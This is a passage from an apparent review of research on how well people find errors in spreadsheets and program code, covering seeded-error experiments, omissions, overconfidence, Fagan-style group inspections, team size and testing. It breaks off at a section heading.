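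Newer research alone can't explain the difference between these figures. For "about half", Panko cited work by Glenford Myers, Richard Selby and Danu Tjahjono. The 2016 paper cites seven studies for its range of 20% to 40%, of which three are by the same people and four are by Adam Porter and various colleagues. Adding lower results could bring down the average, but an experiment in which people found half the errors would still fall outside that range.

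The 2016 range is based on the longest list of studies, which is a reason to prefer it. *Thinking is Bad* cites only Panko's own website for its range. But none of his papers gives the length of the programs, the kinds of error or the time allowed in each study, and any of these could change the result. A safer estimate is that a lone inspector finds between a fifth and three-fifths of the errors in a program. These figures give no reason to think that people review code better than spreadsheets, and people may well review it worse.

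Proofreaders do better, at least with simple mistakes. *Thinking is Bad* puts the detection rate at 85% to 95% when a misspelling isn't a word, such as "ther" for "there". The rate falls to about 70% when the mistake produces another real word, such as "love" for "live", and is far lower for grammatical errors. The 2016 paper reports slightly lower rates, 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones, and a sharp fall in detection as words get longer.

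A proofreader can spot a misspelling such as "ther" without understanding the sentence, but has to read for meaning to catch a real word used by mistake, such as "love". Most spreadsheet errors are like the second kind, because the reviewer has to know what a formula should do to recognise that it is wrong.

### False alarms

Panko's averages leave out false alarms, although some of the experiments provide evidence on them.

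In the 1996 Wall Task experiment, none of the students with correct spreadsheets changed anything, so this group raised no false alarms. The students may simply have been reluctant to change their work, since most of those with wrong spreadsheets changed nothing either. A reviewer who rarely reports anything will raise few false alarms but also find few errors.

In Galletta's 1996 experiment, the printout with the formulas under the values didn't help students find more errors, but it appeared to reduce the number of correct items they reported as wrong. Seeing the formula with the number may have helped them rule out suspected errors. The researchers treated this finding as exploratory, and it needs a separate test. If it holds up, showing the formulas would have a benefit that the detection rate doesn't measure.

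False alarms can be far more common when reviewers check real spreadsheets they don't know well. In the impact study by Powell's team, the auditors raised more than two fruitless queries for every error the developers confirmed. Some of these queries were tentative, but somebody had to look into each one.

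## Which errors escape and why reviewers do not notice

Reviewers who find 60% of errors on average might have about a 60% chance of finding any given error, or they might find some errors nearly every time and others hardly ever. Reading the spreadsheet again would help a lot in the first case but very little in the second.

To find out which errors escape reviewers, researchers have to show the same error to many people and count how many find it. An error is subtle if fewer than half of the reviewers find it and those who missed it agree that it is wrong once they are shown it. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on who the reviewers are and what they expect. For example, clerical mistakes were subtle for Bishop and McDaid's students but not for Howe and Simkin's, who knew to look for them.

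### Anderson's fifteen errors

The most detailed results come from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis at Massey University, which Aurigemma and Panko summarise error by error. Anderson extended the spreadsheet from Galletta's 1996 experiment and seeded it with errors. The 65 reviewers averaged 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience and used spreadsheets for about five hours a week.

| Seeded error | Reviewers who found it |
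|---|---|
| Y2K problem | 2% |
| Error with the VLOOKUP function | 6% |
| Error with the COUNTIF function | 8% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Formula sums values that it should not | 17% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Another error with COUNTIF | 51% |
| Incomplete range of cells | 52% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% |
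| Incorrect range of cells | 57% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |

The average detection rate is 37%. Panko later counted 14 errors rather than 15, but his detection rates, given earlier, fit this table. Eight of the fifteen errors have rates below 50%. Those eight probably all count as subtle, although neither account mentions whether Anderson showed people the errors they had missed.

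Some of the errors that escaped look normal on the screen. A number stored as text looks like any other number, but a sum skips it. A Y2K problem, which comes from writing years with two digits, may cause no trouble for most dates. Spotting other errors requires knowing a function well, such as VLOOKUP, which fetches a value from a table, or COUNTIF, which counts the cells that meet a condition. But knowledge of the function can't be the whole explanation, since 8% of the reviewers found one COUNTIF error and 51% found the other. Subtle errors can also be nontechnical. Most of the reviewers, who were experienced users, missed a formula that added two numbers instead of multiplying them.

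At the other end of the table, seven different errors have detection rates between 51% and 58%. We would expect more variation if the rate depended only on how hard each error was to see. Perhaps about four in ten reviewers never examined those cells properly, in which case not much more than 60% could have caught even an easy error. Results for each reviewer would show whether this explanation is right.

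Anderson chose the errors, so the list may not resemble the ones people make. Aurigemma and Panko's own experiment used natural errors, but each reviewer checked just one of the 44 spreadsheets. Almost every error had only one chance of being found, so the results can only show which types of error are harder to find. Reviewers found 39 of 81 errors (48%) in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything, and 11 of 16 errors (69%) in which the builder had the right idea but carried it out badly. Sixteen errors are too few to be sure of the difference, but if it is real, the harder type was also by far the more common.

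### Errors that are hard to prove

Eureka errors, which Lorge and Solomon named in 1955, are easy to prove. If the formula for the cost of the brick wall uses the price of lava rock, a reviewer can prove the mistake by pointing to the labels.

Cassandra errors, named after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, are the ones that student teams ignored despite a warning. Panko also describes them as difficult to prove even after someone has found them. The two descriptions don't always match, because a team in a hurry can ignore a warning that is easy to prove. Difficulty of proof is the more useful criterion for a reviewer.

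Accounting provides plausible examples. Suppose a company buys a machine that will last ten years, and the person building its income statement records the whole price as a first-year expense. A reviewer who objects has to explain depreciation, the rule that spreads the cost over the machine's life, to someone who may never have heard of it. Panko later removed a capital purchase from a task of this kind because most students could not handle it.

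In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) had 132 business students build an income statement alone, in pairs or in groups of four. The cell error rate was 5.6% for people working alone, 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. Groups were very good at avoiding omissions and did quite well on Eureka errors, which are obvious once someone points them out. They did less well on Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove to the rest of the group even when one member spots them. Groups also missed many typing errors, because the other members were often looking away while one typed.

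These students were building a spreadsheet together, not reviewing one, but a reviewer who finds a Cassandra error also has to persuade the builder to correct it. If an experiment counts only the errors reviewers report, that error counts as caught even if the builder would have rejected the report.

A Cassandra error can still be subtle in the sense defined above if "showing" someone the error includes showing them the evidence, such as the accounting rule and a worked example. If two competent people still disagree after seeing all the evidence, they have a difference of opinion, and neither has found an error in the other's work.

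### Why omissions are hard to see

In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips and memory lapses, 40% to 60% for errors in formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson's reviewers caught slips much less often than that, as 32% found a typing error in the data and 55% found a 25 that should have been C25. Panko drew on studies of both building and testing, so his estimates may partly reflect how often builders catch their own slips as they work.

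Allwood's 1984 study of students solving mathematical problems shows a similar pattern. The students made 327 errors and caught many of them along the way. Panko summarises the results by type:

| Type of error | Share of errors made | Share the students caught | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Wrong method or other faulty mathematical thinking | About 25% | 48% for method, 25% for the rest | 40% |
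| Skipped step | 9% | None | 29% |

Skipped steps were rare when the students made them, but common among the errors that survived.

In Panko's 1999 experiment, reviewers of other people's spreadsheets also found omissions much less often than other errors. In Anderson's experiment, however, reviewers found the omitted variable more often than any other error. The results probably differ because an omission can be an item missing from a formula or one missing from the whole sheet.

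The Wall Task can illustrate both. Suppose the builder enters the 20% benefit rate in B6 but forgets to use it, so that the labour cost in B7 is =B4*B5. The brick bid falls from $1,372.80 to $1,248. A careful reader can catch this without the instructions, because the sheet contains a benefit rate that no formula uses. But if the builder forgets the crew size, the sheet has no such clue, and each cell looks right when the reader checks it. According to Aurigemma and Panko, Anderson's spreadsheet contained few errors like this, where the model lacks something the task required.

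To find a missing item, a reviewer has to start from a list of what should be there, usually the builder's instructions. But people can overlook items even in written instructions. The students who left out the crew size had a written problem that mentioned "crews of two". Panko thinks the wording overloaded their memory by giving the crew, the days and the hours almost together, and considers omissions unusually frequent on this task. Omissions made up 53% of the errors in one Wall Task experiment, compared with 31% on another task.

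Omissions also matter on other tasks. Brown and Gould had nine experienced developers build 27 spreadsheets, and 63% of them contained errors. The figure drops to 44% when omissions are not counted, so omissions were the only errors in about five of the spreadsheets.

Most omissions are good examples of subtle errors because people readily agree that they are errors once somebody points them out. This also helps explain why Panko and Halverson's groups avoided them so well, because one member may remember the crew size when another forgets it. A reviewer is less likely to catch an error when the builder has misunderstood the situation, because the reviewer may misunderstand it too.

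### Borderline cases

Some formulas are wrong but give the right number with the current inputs. In the Wall Task, the crew has two members and the wall is two feet thick. If the person building the spreadsheet clicks on the thickness instead of the crew size, the formula for labour hours becomes =B1*B2*B10 and still gives 48, so both bids are correct. If the contractor reuses the sheet for a wall three feet thick, it will show 72 labour hours for the same crew and the same three days.

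Panko would classify a formula that mistakenly uses a wall's thickness as a qualitative error, since no value is wrong yet, and points out that such errors can be extremely serious. The error can also be subtle, because a tester who compares the bids with a hand calculation will find nothing, even though anyone who sees the formula beside the labels will agree that the thickness doesn't belong in it.

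A hard-coded profit margin is less clearly an error, and some reviewers would call it a matter of style. Panko notes that many qualitative errors lack a good external standard. If the firm has a written rule against hard-coding, a reviewer can cite it. Otherwise, even people who understand the formula may disagree about whether it needs correcting.

An assumption the builder can defend is not an error, even if the reviewer would have chosen a different one. Suppose the instructions had left the builder to estimate how long the job would take, and the builder chose three days where the reviewer would have allowed four. Allowing four days would raise the brick bid to $1,622.40, a bigger change than many errors cause. The reviewer should question the estimate, but reporting it as an error would be a false alarm. Three days would be an error if the instructions specified four, or if the builder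 had meant to enter four.

Builders can also choose assumptions to get the result they want. Panko calls this "puffery" and accepts that some of it is inevitable and that the point at which it becomes blameworthy is unclear. To judge such cases, reviewers need to know why the builder chose the assumption, which they can't learn by reading the formulas more carefully.

### Attention and suspicion

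Panko explains missed errors largely through general psychology. People can attend to only a small part of what is in front of them, but they think they see all of it. They also tend to accept the first answer that comes to mind. Panko borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, but it actually costs five. Working through the sum exposes the mistake, but this slower thinking is tiring, and people rarely see the need for it when an answer feels right.

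The same thing could easily happen to someone reading the Wall Task sheet without a crew size, because its arithmetic is correct.

People often start checking only when a result looks odd. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked people to think aloud while solving two statistical problems. Participants caught 25 of their 56 errors, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. Instructions to check each step eliminated nine errors, but participants tended to follow them in a routine way or without much thought.

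An error that gives a plausible number will not arouse this kind of suspicion. A brick bid of $998.40 doesn't look extreme to someone who has never priced a wall. Allwood's students in the 1984 study also went back over their work as a precaution, and according to Panko they often found errors this way that had not made them suspicious. None of their checks caught a skipped step.

### What reviewers' clicks show

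Most of this account is based on studies of people who were not reviewing spreadsheets. Allwood's students were solving problems and checking their own work, whereas a reviewer sets out to find someone else's errors and doesn't need an odd result to start looking. Panko takes the similar error rates in many fields as support for applying the same psychology to spreadsheets. He writes in *Thinking is Bad* that if spreadsheet studies had given different rates, "the spreadsheet research would certainly be wrong". That goes too far, because no evidence about spreadsheets could then count against the theory.

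A little direct evidence comes from *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, in which Bishop and McDaid (2008) mapped which cells the 47 people in their earlier experiment had selected. Reviewers concentrated on totals and bottom-line values, and selected formulas more often than data. In a row or column of equivalent formulas, they typically checked the first cell and skipped many of the others. Students did this more than professionals.

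Skipping copied formulas saves time, but a reviewer can then miss one that differs. In Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet, a row of formulas ends in a typed number, 235600. Someone who checks only the start of the row will miss it.

Bishop and McDaid built a tool that highlights the cells a reviewer has not yet selected for at least 0.3 seconds. They gave it to eight software students and had another eight work without it. The tool raised the share of cells inspected from 64% to 90%, but the share of errors corrected rose only from 59% to 62%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors.

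The earlier experiment had suggested a much larger benefit. Bishop and McDaid fitted a line to its results, on which someone who inspected 90% of the cells would correct about 77% of the errors. The test of the tool had only eight people in each group, so the tool may have helped more than the results show. But the small gain supports the suspicion that people who selected more cells in the earlier experiment did better because they were more skilled or motivated.

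Selecting a cell for 0.3 seconds also doesn't mean that a reviewer has understood it. Bishop and McDaid found that nearly all the professionals looked exactly twice at the formula with the wrong spending limit, but most failed to correct it. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first visit and 12 on the second, and those who missed it spent only slightly less. Nobody corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. By the definition above, the error was subtle for professionals but not for students, most of whom corrected it.

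Reviewers can also stop searching too early because they have found one fault. When the professionals failed to repair the formula with two faults, most of their attempts corrected the cell reference but left the mistaken multiplication.

These records show which cells people selected, not what they read or thought, and a person can read a number on the screen without clicking on it. Still, the records support part of the psychological account. Reviewers leave cells unexamined, but they also miss errors in formulas they have looked at long enough to read.

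### Speed and fatigue

Inspection rules for code limit reading speed and session length, but nobody has established equivalent limits for spreadsheets. Comparisons between people can mislead about the effect of speed. Bishop and McDaid's professionals worked faster than the students and corrected more errors, but they might have done worse if they had hurried.

Panko expects most spreadsheet errors to be in the parts that look easy, where reviewers may be tempted to spend less effort. Most spreadsheets probably have many more short formulas than long ones. Longer formulas do need extra time, because Panko found lower detection rates for them in his 1999 experiment.

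Boredom may matter as well as pressure. Swain and Guttman, in a handbook that Panko cites, double the expected error rate when a task involves very little stress, even for experienced workers. Their figure covers errors people make while doing a task, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a bored reviewer would find errors.

### Overconfidence

People who think a spreadsheet is correct have little reason to keep checking it. In the income-statement experiment described earlier, students working alone greatly underestimated their chance of an error. Panko also tested groups of three, who put their chance of an error at 13% on average, while 27% of their spreadsheets had one. The groups' estimates were more accurate than those of students working alone mainly because the groups made fewer errors, not because they were less confident.

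Experienced builders can be overconfident too. All nine of Brown and Gould's developers made at least one error, yet on average they described themselves as "quite confident". Panko cautions that this was only four on a five-point scale and may have meant moderate confidence, so he asked students for a percentage instead.

In a second experiment, Panko tried to reduce overconfidence with a warning. Fifty-five students each built an income statement and a Wall Task spreadsheet. Before they started, 28 read that 80% of earlier students had failed the income statement and 40% had failed the Wall Task. The other 27 received no warning.

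| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Estimated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Students with both spreadsheets correct | 7% | 25% |

The estimates are averages for a single spreadsheet. Both groups became more confident as they worked, perhaps because they caught some errors and took this as a sign of skill. By the end, the difference between their estimates was no longer statistically significant.

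Panko compared these estimates with the share of students who got at least one of two spreadsheets wrong (93% without a warning and 75% with one), which makes the students look more overconfident than they were. If errors in the two spreadsheets are independent, a 31% chance of an error in each implies a 52% chance of at least one error, and a 43% chance implies 68%. On this calculation, the students without a warning were still far too confident (52% against 93%), but those with a warning were fairly realistic (68% against 75%).

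The improvement in accuracy is less certain. The percentages correspond to two of the 27 students without a warning and seven of the 28 with one, a difference that is significant only in a one-sided test. The experiment also didn't show whether the warning made students check more or build more carefully.

Less is known about overconfidence in people who review others' work, although Panko found it in his 1999 experiment. In a study by Reithel and colleagues, people shown four kinds of spreadsheet were most confident in the long, well-formatted one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. Panko suggests that people may stop judging a spreadsheet when it looks professional and is too big to check easily. Reithel's study measured confidence, so this explanation remains a guess.

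Research on other tasks suggests that detailed feedback helps more than experience alone. Expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyse it, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers, who deal constantly but have no reason to study the outcomes, are no better than other people at judging their chances. Spreadsheet reviewers seldom learn about the errors they missed.

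## Inspection by several people

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed, provided the two don't miss the same ones. IBM developed a formal method of group review in the 1970s, and Panko later tried a version of it on spreadsheets. Groups find more errors than individuals, but each extra person adds less than a simple calculation predicts, and meeting as a group seems to add very little.

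### Fagan's method

Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM are the model for most later ones. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he recommends a team of about four. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The others are the program's designer, its coder and a tester. If one person did all three jobs, other programmers fill the empty roles.

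The inspection has five steps:

1. **Overview.** The author explains to the whole team what the program has to do. Fagan requires this step for designs but not for code.
2. **Preparation.** Each member reads the material alone in order to understand it, using checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections turned up.
3. **Meeting.** A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the program and covers every piece of logic at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
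4. **Rework.** The moderator writes a report within a day, and the author resolves every item in it.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks the corrections. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Paraphrasing would suit the Wall Task sheet. When the sheet omits the crew size, a reader who reaches B4 has to say something like "labour hours are the days times the hours per day", and the others can then ask how many people are working.

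The written record also tells programmers which errors they tend to make. Fagan insists that managers must never use it to appraise anyone's performance.

In 1975, programmers at the insurance company Aetna tried the method on a program of 4,439 lines. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later testing found another eight per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan puts the detection rate at 82%. The true rate may be lower, because the total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. About half of the errors the inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic, which is encouraging because lone reviewers often overlook omissions.

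### Reading speed and session length

Fagan limits a session to two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that, and allows two sessions a day. For systems programs, such as parts of an operating system, the method allows an hour for every 125 lines of code in preparation and every 150 lines in the meeting. Panko also recommends a two-hour limit, and collects the data behind the range of 100 to 200 lines an hour mentioned earlier:

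| Source of the data | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 |
| | 150 | 1.2 |
| | 200 | 0.6 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 |
| | 450 | 1.5 |
| | 750 | 0.8 |
| Weller, teams of three | Under 200 | 2.4 |
| | 200 or more | 1.2 |
| Weller, teams of four | Under 200 | 3.1 |
| | 200 or more | 2.5 |

Faster readers found fewer errors per line in every case. But these figures come from inspections of real programs, and people may read simple, clean code faster because they have less reason to stop. That would make speed look more harmful than it is.

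Russell's figures also imply that teams found roughly the same number of errors per hour at all three speeds (5.6, 6.8 and 6.0). A team that reads five times as fast therefore misses far more errors in the lines it covers. For someone who needs a whole model to be right, those missed errors matter more than the number found per hour.

No single inspection speed suits all code. The Aetna team prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539, several times Fagan's rates for systems programs, and still achieved the 82%.

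One small comparison suggests that people find more spreadsheet errors when they have to keep looking. The students in Panko's 1999 experiment had to search for 45 minutes, and they found 63% of the errors. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, mentions another group, left out of the original paper, whose members could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They took 32 minutes on average and found 52%. With eight errors to find, the difference is about one error per person. Panko doesn't give the size of the second group or explain how the students ended up in it, so the result is only suggestive. It does fit the overconfidence described earlier, since these students stopped with nearly half of the errors still in the spreadsheet.

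### Panko's groups of three

After working alone, the 60 students in the 1999 experiment inspected the same spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three. The groups found an average of 83% of the eight seeded errors, up from 63% for students working alone, so the average number missed fell from about three to between one and two.

In Panko's study, groups improved on individuals most for the errors that individuals found hardest. However, no group discovered a new error while working together. The groups only merged what their members had already found, and one group failed to report an error that a member had caught. Panko therefore questioned whether the group stage was necessary.

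Johnson and Tjahjono found a similar pattern in program code, although their reviewers did much worse. According to Panko, individuals caught 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three caught 44% on average. The best team caught 63%, no more than the average student caught working alone on Panko's spreadsheet.

### Why extra reviewers add less than expected

If each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding an error, and the reviewers' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* reviewers finds it is

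D = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If three reviewers each find 63% of the errors independently, together they should find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. Panko's groups found only 83%. For three of Johnson and Tjahjono's reviewers, the same formula gives 54%, but the actual figure was 44%.

The error that one of Panko's groups lost explains little of the gap, because it was one of 160 cases (20 groups with eight errors each). Differences in skill between reviewers don't explain the gap either, because if researchers form the groups at random, strong and weak reviewers balance out and the formula still gives the right average.

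Differences between errors do lower the result. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding half of the errors and a 36% chance of finding the other half. The average is still 63%, but the reviewers now tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones:

| Independent reviewers | All errors equally hard (63%) | Half at 90%, half at 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 79% |
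| 3 | 95% | 87% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

Three reviewers would find nearly all of the easier errors but only 74% of the harder ones, or 87% overall. If the split were slightly wider, with a single reviewer catching 96% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, three reviewers would find 83%, the same as Panko's groups. Unequal difficulty alone could therefore account for the shortfall. Other mixtures would also give 83%, so this doesn't show how hard Panko's eight errors were.

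The same calculation works with the measured detection rates for Anderson's fifteen errors. If every error had the average rate of 37%, three independent reviewers would be expected to find 75% of them. With the actual rates, the expected figure is 66%. Three reviewers would have only a 6% chance of catching the Y2K problem, and ten would have an 18% chance.

The calculation also explains why Panko's groups gained most on hard errors. An error that one person finds 90% of the time leaves little room for improvement. Adding two more reviewers helps most, by 38 percentage points, with errors that one person finds about 42% of the time. The gain is smaller for the hardest errors, so adding reviewers of the same kind does little to catch an error such as a missing row that none of them would think to look for.

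### Estimating the errors that remain

When two people review separately, the overlap between their lists of errors gives a rough idea of how many they both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and eight errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If that person also found two-thirds of all the errors, the 10 on the second list are two-thirds of 15. The estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the number of shared errors:

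12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on luck. If the lists had shared six errors instead of eight, it would be 20, with four still to find. False alarms that only one person reports also raise the estimate, so somebody has to remove them first.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer caught it. Usually the errors that the first reviewer caught are easier to find. Suppose a spreadsheet has 20 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of ten of them and a 36% chance of finding each of the other ten. On average, each reviewer will find 12.6 errors, and 9.4 of them will be on both lists. The method will then give an estimate of about 17 errors in total. Since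 the two lists together contain about 16, the reviewers will conclude that roughly one error is left, when there are actually about four.

Shared blind spots make this worse. If neither reviewer has read the builder's instructions, neither can notice if the sheet leaves out something in them. Five such omissions would raise the true total in the first example from 15 to 20 without changing either list. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a spreadsheet is clean, but a high estimate that excludes false alarms is a good reason to keep looking.

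### Team size and repeat inspections

The best evidence on team size comes from Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company whose developers were writing a compiler with more than 55,000 new lines of code. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months. For each inspection, they randomly chose whether one, two or four reviewers would join the author, and whether one or two teams would inspect the code. They also chose the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

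Teams of two found more errors per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting the same number of people into two separate teams made no difference. In some inspections the author had to correct the first team's errors before the second team began. This brought no clear benefit. With two-person teams it also raised the typical wait for the final meeting from 10 working days to 20, although only four inspections used that arrangement.

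It is puzzling that teams of four did not find nearly twice as many errors as teams of two. Their individual members found as many errors as the members of smaller teams, and the members' lists rarely overlapped. Porter and colleagues point out that the larger teams threw out more of their members' findings at the meeting, and suspect that some of these were real errors.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, and 26 used a single team of two. A simulation the researchers ran beforehand suggested that five inspections of each kind would be enough to reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate, but most of the simulated code had between 53 and 107 errors per thousand lines. The real inspections typically found 12 per thousand lines. Unless the inspectors missed most of the errors, the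 real code had far fewer errors than the simulated code, which makes differences harder to detect.

Nobody knew how many errors the code contained, so the researchers had hoped to estimate the total from the overlap between the errors each reviewer found. They gave up because reviewers often found no errors in common, which makes the formula divide by zero.

Other industrial data conflict. Weller's teams of four, in the table above, found about 50% more errors than teams of three, while a study by Buck found no difference between teams of three, four and five. Neither study assigned teams at random, and a company may well give a larger team to code it expects to be troublesome. The Lucent experiment deserves more weight because it did assign teams at random. It supports adding a second reviewer but leaves the value of a third and fourth uncertain.

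Who reviews the code seems to matter more than how many teams do it. In *What Makes Inspections Work?* (1997), Porter and Votta describe a later analysis of the same inspections. The code's size and function and who reviewed it together accounted for 50% of the variation in how many errors an inspection found, compared with 3% for the number of reviewers and teams and the order of their work.

### What the meeting adds

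Fagan expected people to find most errors during the meeting, but later measurements vary widely. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) compares two studies of inspections at AT&T, which then owned the Lucent business. Inspectors first found only about 5% of the errors at the meeting in Votta's study of design inspections, compared with about 30% in the code inspections described above.

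The researchers asked developers how they prepared. Some searched for errors beforehand and used the meeting to report them. Others read only to understand the code and left the search for the meeting, which is closer to Fagan's advice. Teams with more developers of the second kind would find more errors in the meeting. In the notes from the code inspections, only 30% of the errors first found in meetings came from a visible discussion. The rest may have come from people looking at the code again.

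McCarthy and colleagues tested this with three-person teams, who looked for naturally occurring errors in two specifications, documents that describe what a program must do. The specifications had 42 and 26 known errors. In some teams, members read to understand the document and then met to find errors. In others, they searched alone and then met. In the rest, they searched alone twice, without meeting. Each stage could last up to two and a half hours, so the second solitary search had the same time limit as the meeting it replaced.

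The experiment eventually included 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. Porter and Votta report that the teams that never met found the most errors, because their second search turned up more new ones than the meetings did. In another experiment, *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared 31 teams' results before and after they met. At every level of severity, the members' combined lists contained more real errors than the lists the teams agreed on, so the teams lost more errors in meetings than they found there. The same happened in Panko's spreadsheet groups, which found nothing new and lost one error.

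One possible reason is that people in a group leave the work to others when they think their own contribution isn't needed, which *The Optimal Team Size* (2000) calls free riding.

Meetings do help remove false alarms. About half of the issues that Lucent's reviewers wrote down while reading alone were false alarms, and most of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance. Only 13% were errors that would affect how the program worked. The teams dropped 26% of the issues at their meetings. Without a meeting, the author has to separate the real issues from the false alarms alone, and may reject a Cassandra error, one that is real but hard to prove, because nobody is there to argue for it.

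For finding errors, a second solitary reading is a better use of time than a meeting. A short meeting afterwards can still settle which reported errors are real, preferably under a rule that nobody may drop a report just because the other reviewers hadn't noticed the problem.

### Checklists and assigned perspectives

Separate readers help most when they miss different things. Giving everyone the same checklist does little to achieve this, and may even direct them all to the same places. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) lists several weaknesses of checklists. They usually reflect past errors, so readers may overlook new kinds. They often contain too many questions and rarely explain how to answer them. They also don't require readers to write down how they reached an answer, and they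 make everyone check everything.

Porter and Votta describe an experiment in which 48 graduate students and 21 professionals inspected specifications in teams of three. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers who had no instructions. Teams did better when each member followed a separate procedure for finding one class of error. These readers found more errors of the class assigned to them and no fewer errors of other classes.

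In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document, such as a tester or a maintainer, and produces something that person would need. A reviewer reading as a tester might write test cases, which is hard to do without working out what the code is for. Laitenberger's team compared this method with checklists in three studies of code inspection with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs who used different perspectives found more errors than pairs who used a checklist, and spent less effort per error.

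Other results are less favourable. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams* reports no significant difference between the two methods among 54 undergraduates inspecting software designs. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two student experiments that did not reproduce the advantage of assigning classes of error, although an analysis combining five such experiments still favoured it. In another study, students assigned a different set of procedures found fewer errors than students who read as they liked. The researchers attributed this to differences in experience.

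The professionals' results are more relevant to people reviewing each other's work, and they favour assigned perspectives. But these experiments used code, designs and specifications, so applying the method to spreadsheets involves some guesswork. For the Wall Task, one reader could act as the contractor and, before opening the sheet, use the instructions to list everything the bid must cover. That reader would have a good chance of noticing a missing crew size. A second reader could work out the brick bid by hand and then read the formulas. A third could prepare the sheet for a different wall, changing each input in turn, and would soon find a profit margin typed into a formula.

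### Building together and inspecting together

Several people can also build a spreadsheet together. In the experiment by Panko and Halverson described earlier, the three extra people in a group of four prevented or caught about 66% of the errors that people made when working alone. One reviewer of a finished spreadsheet finds about 60% of its errors. The comparison is loose because the tasks and people differed, but it suggests that three additional builders may prevent or catch only slightly more errors than one later reviewer would find.

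The smaller improvement for pairs wasn't statistically significant. Panko and Halverson also found at least one error in 64% of the spreadsheets built by groups of four, compared with 78% for pairs and 79% for individuals. When they gave the same task to 49 MBA students, the cell error rate was only 1.0%, about half that of the groups of four, so who builds a spreadsheet may matter more than how many people build it.

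People who build something together share a screen and hear each other's reasoning, so one person's misreading of the task can easily spread to the whole group. They are then poorly placed to review the result independently. Fagan's method keeps the author on the team to answer questions, but adds people who did not write the program and puts an outsider in charge.

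## Tests, independent rebuilding and audit software

People can check a spreadsheet without reading every formula by testing it, building it a second time or running audit software on it. These checks can catch errors that readers miss, but researchers have studied most of them less than they have studied inspection.

### Known answers and extreme inputs

Panko considers the lack of known right answers, or the *oracle problem*, the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets.

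Extreme inputs can make the right answer easier to find. If the wall in the Wall Task has zero thickness, it needs no materials, so both bids should equal the $576 of labour plus 30%, or $748.80. A sheet that applies the profit margin only to materials will show $576. A sheet that multiplies by the thickness where it should use the crew size will show zero. The sheet without a crew size will show $374.40, but a tester who has also forgotten the crew size will expect that figure.

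Panko thinks the common advice to test with typical and extreme values is not enough, because people tend to pick inputs that will confirm their work is right. A good tester looks for inputs that might break the spreadsheet, such as a negative number of workers or a word in place of a number. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) warns that choosing such cases takes a great deal of training and experience, which spreadsheet developers rarely have.

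Many offices rely on a weaker check, in which a colleague judges whether the results seem reasonable. Panko considers this a good start but knows of no evidence that it greatly reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

Tests are easier to set up when somebody changes a spreadsheet that already works. In *regression testing*, the tester saves a set of inputs and results before the change, enters the same inputs afterwards and checks that the results match wherever the change should have had no effect. Nobody has to work out the right answers, but the saved results include the effects of any error already in the sheet, such as an omitted crew size, so the test won't catch it.

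### Reconciliation totals

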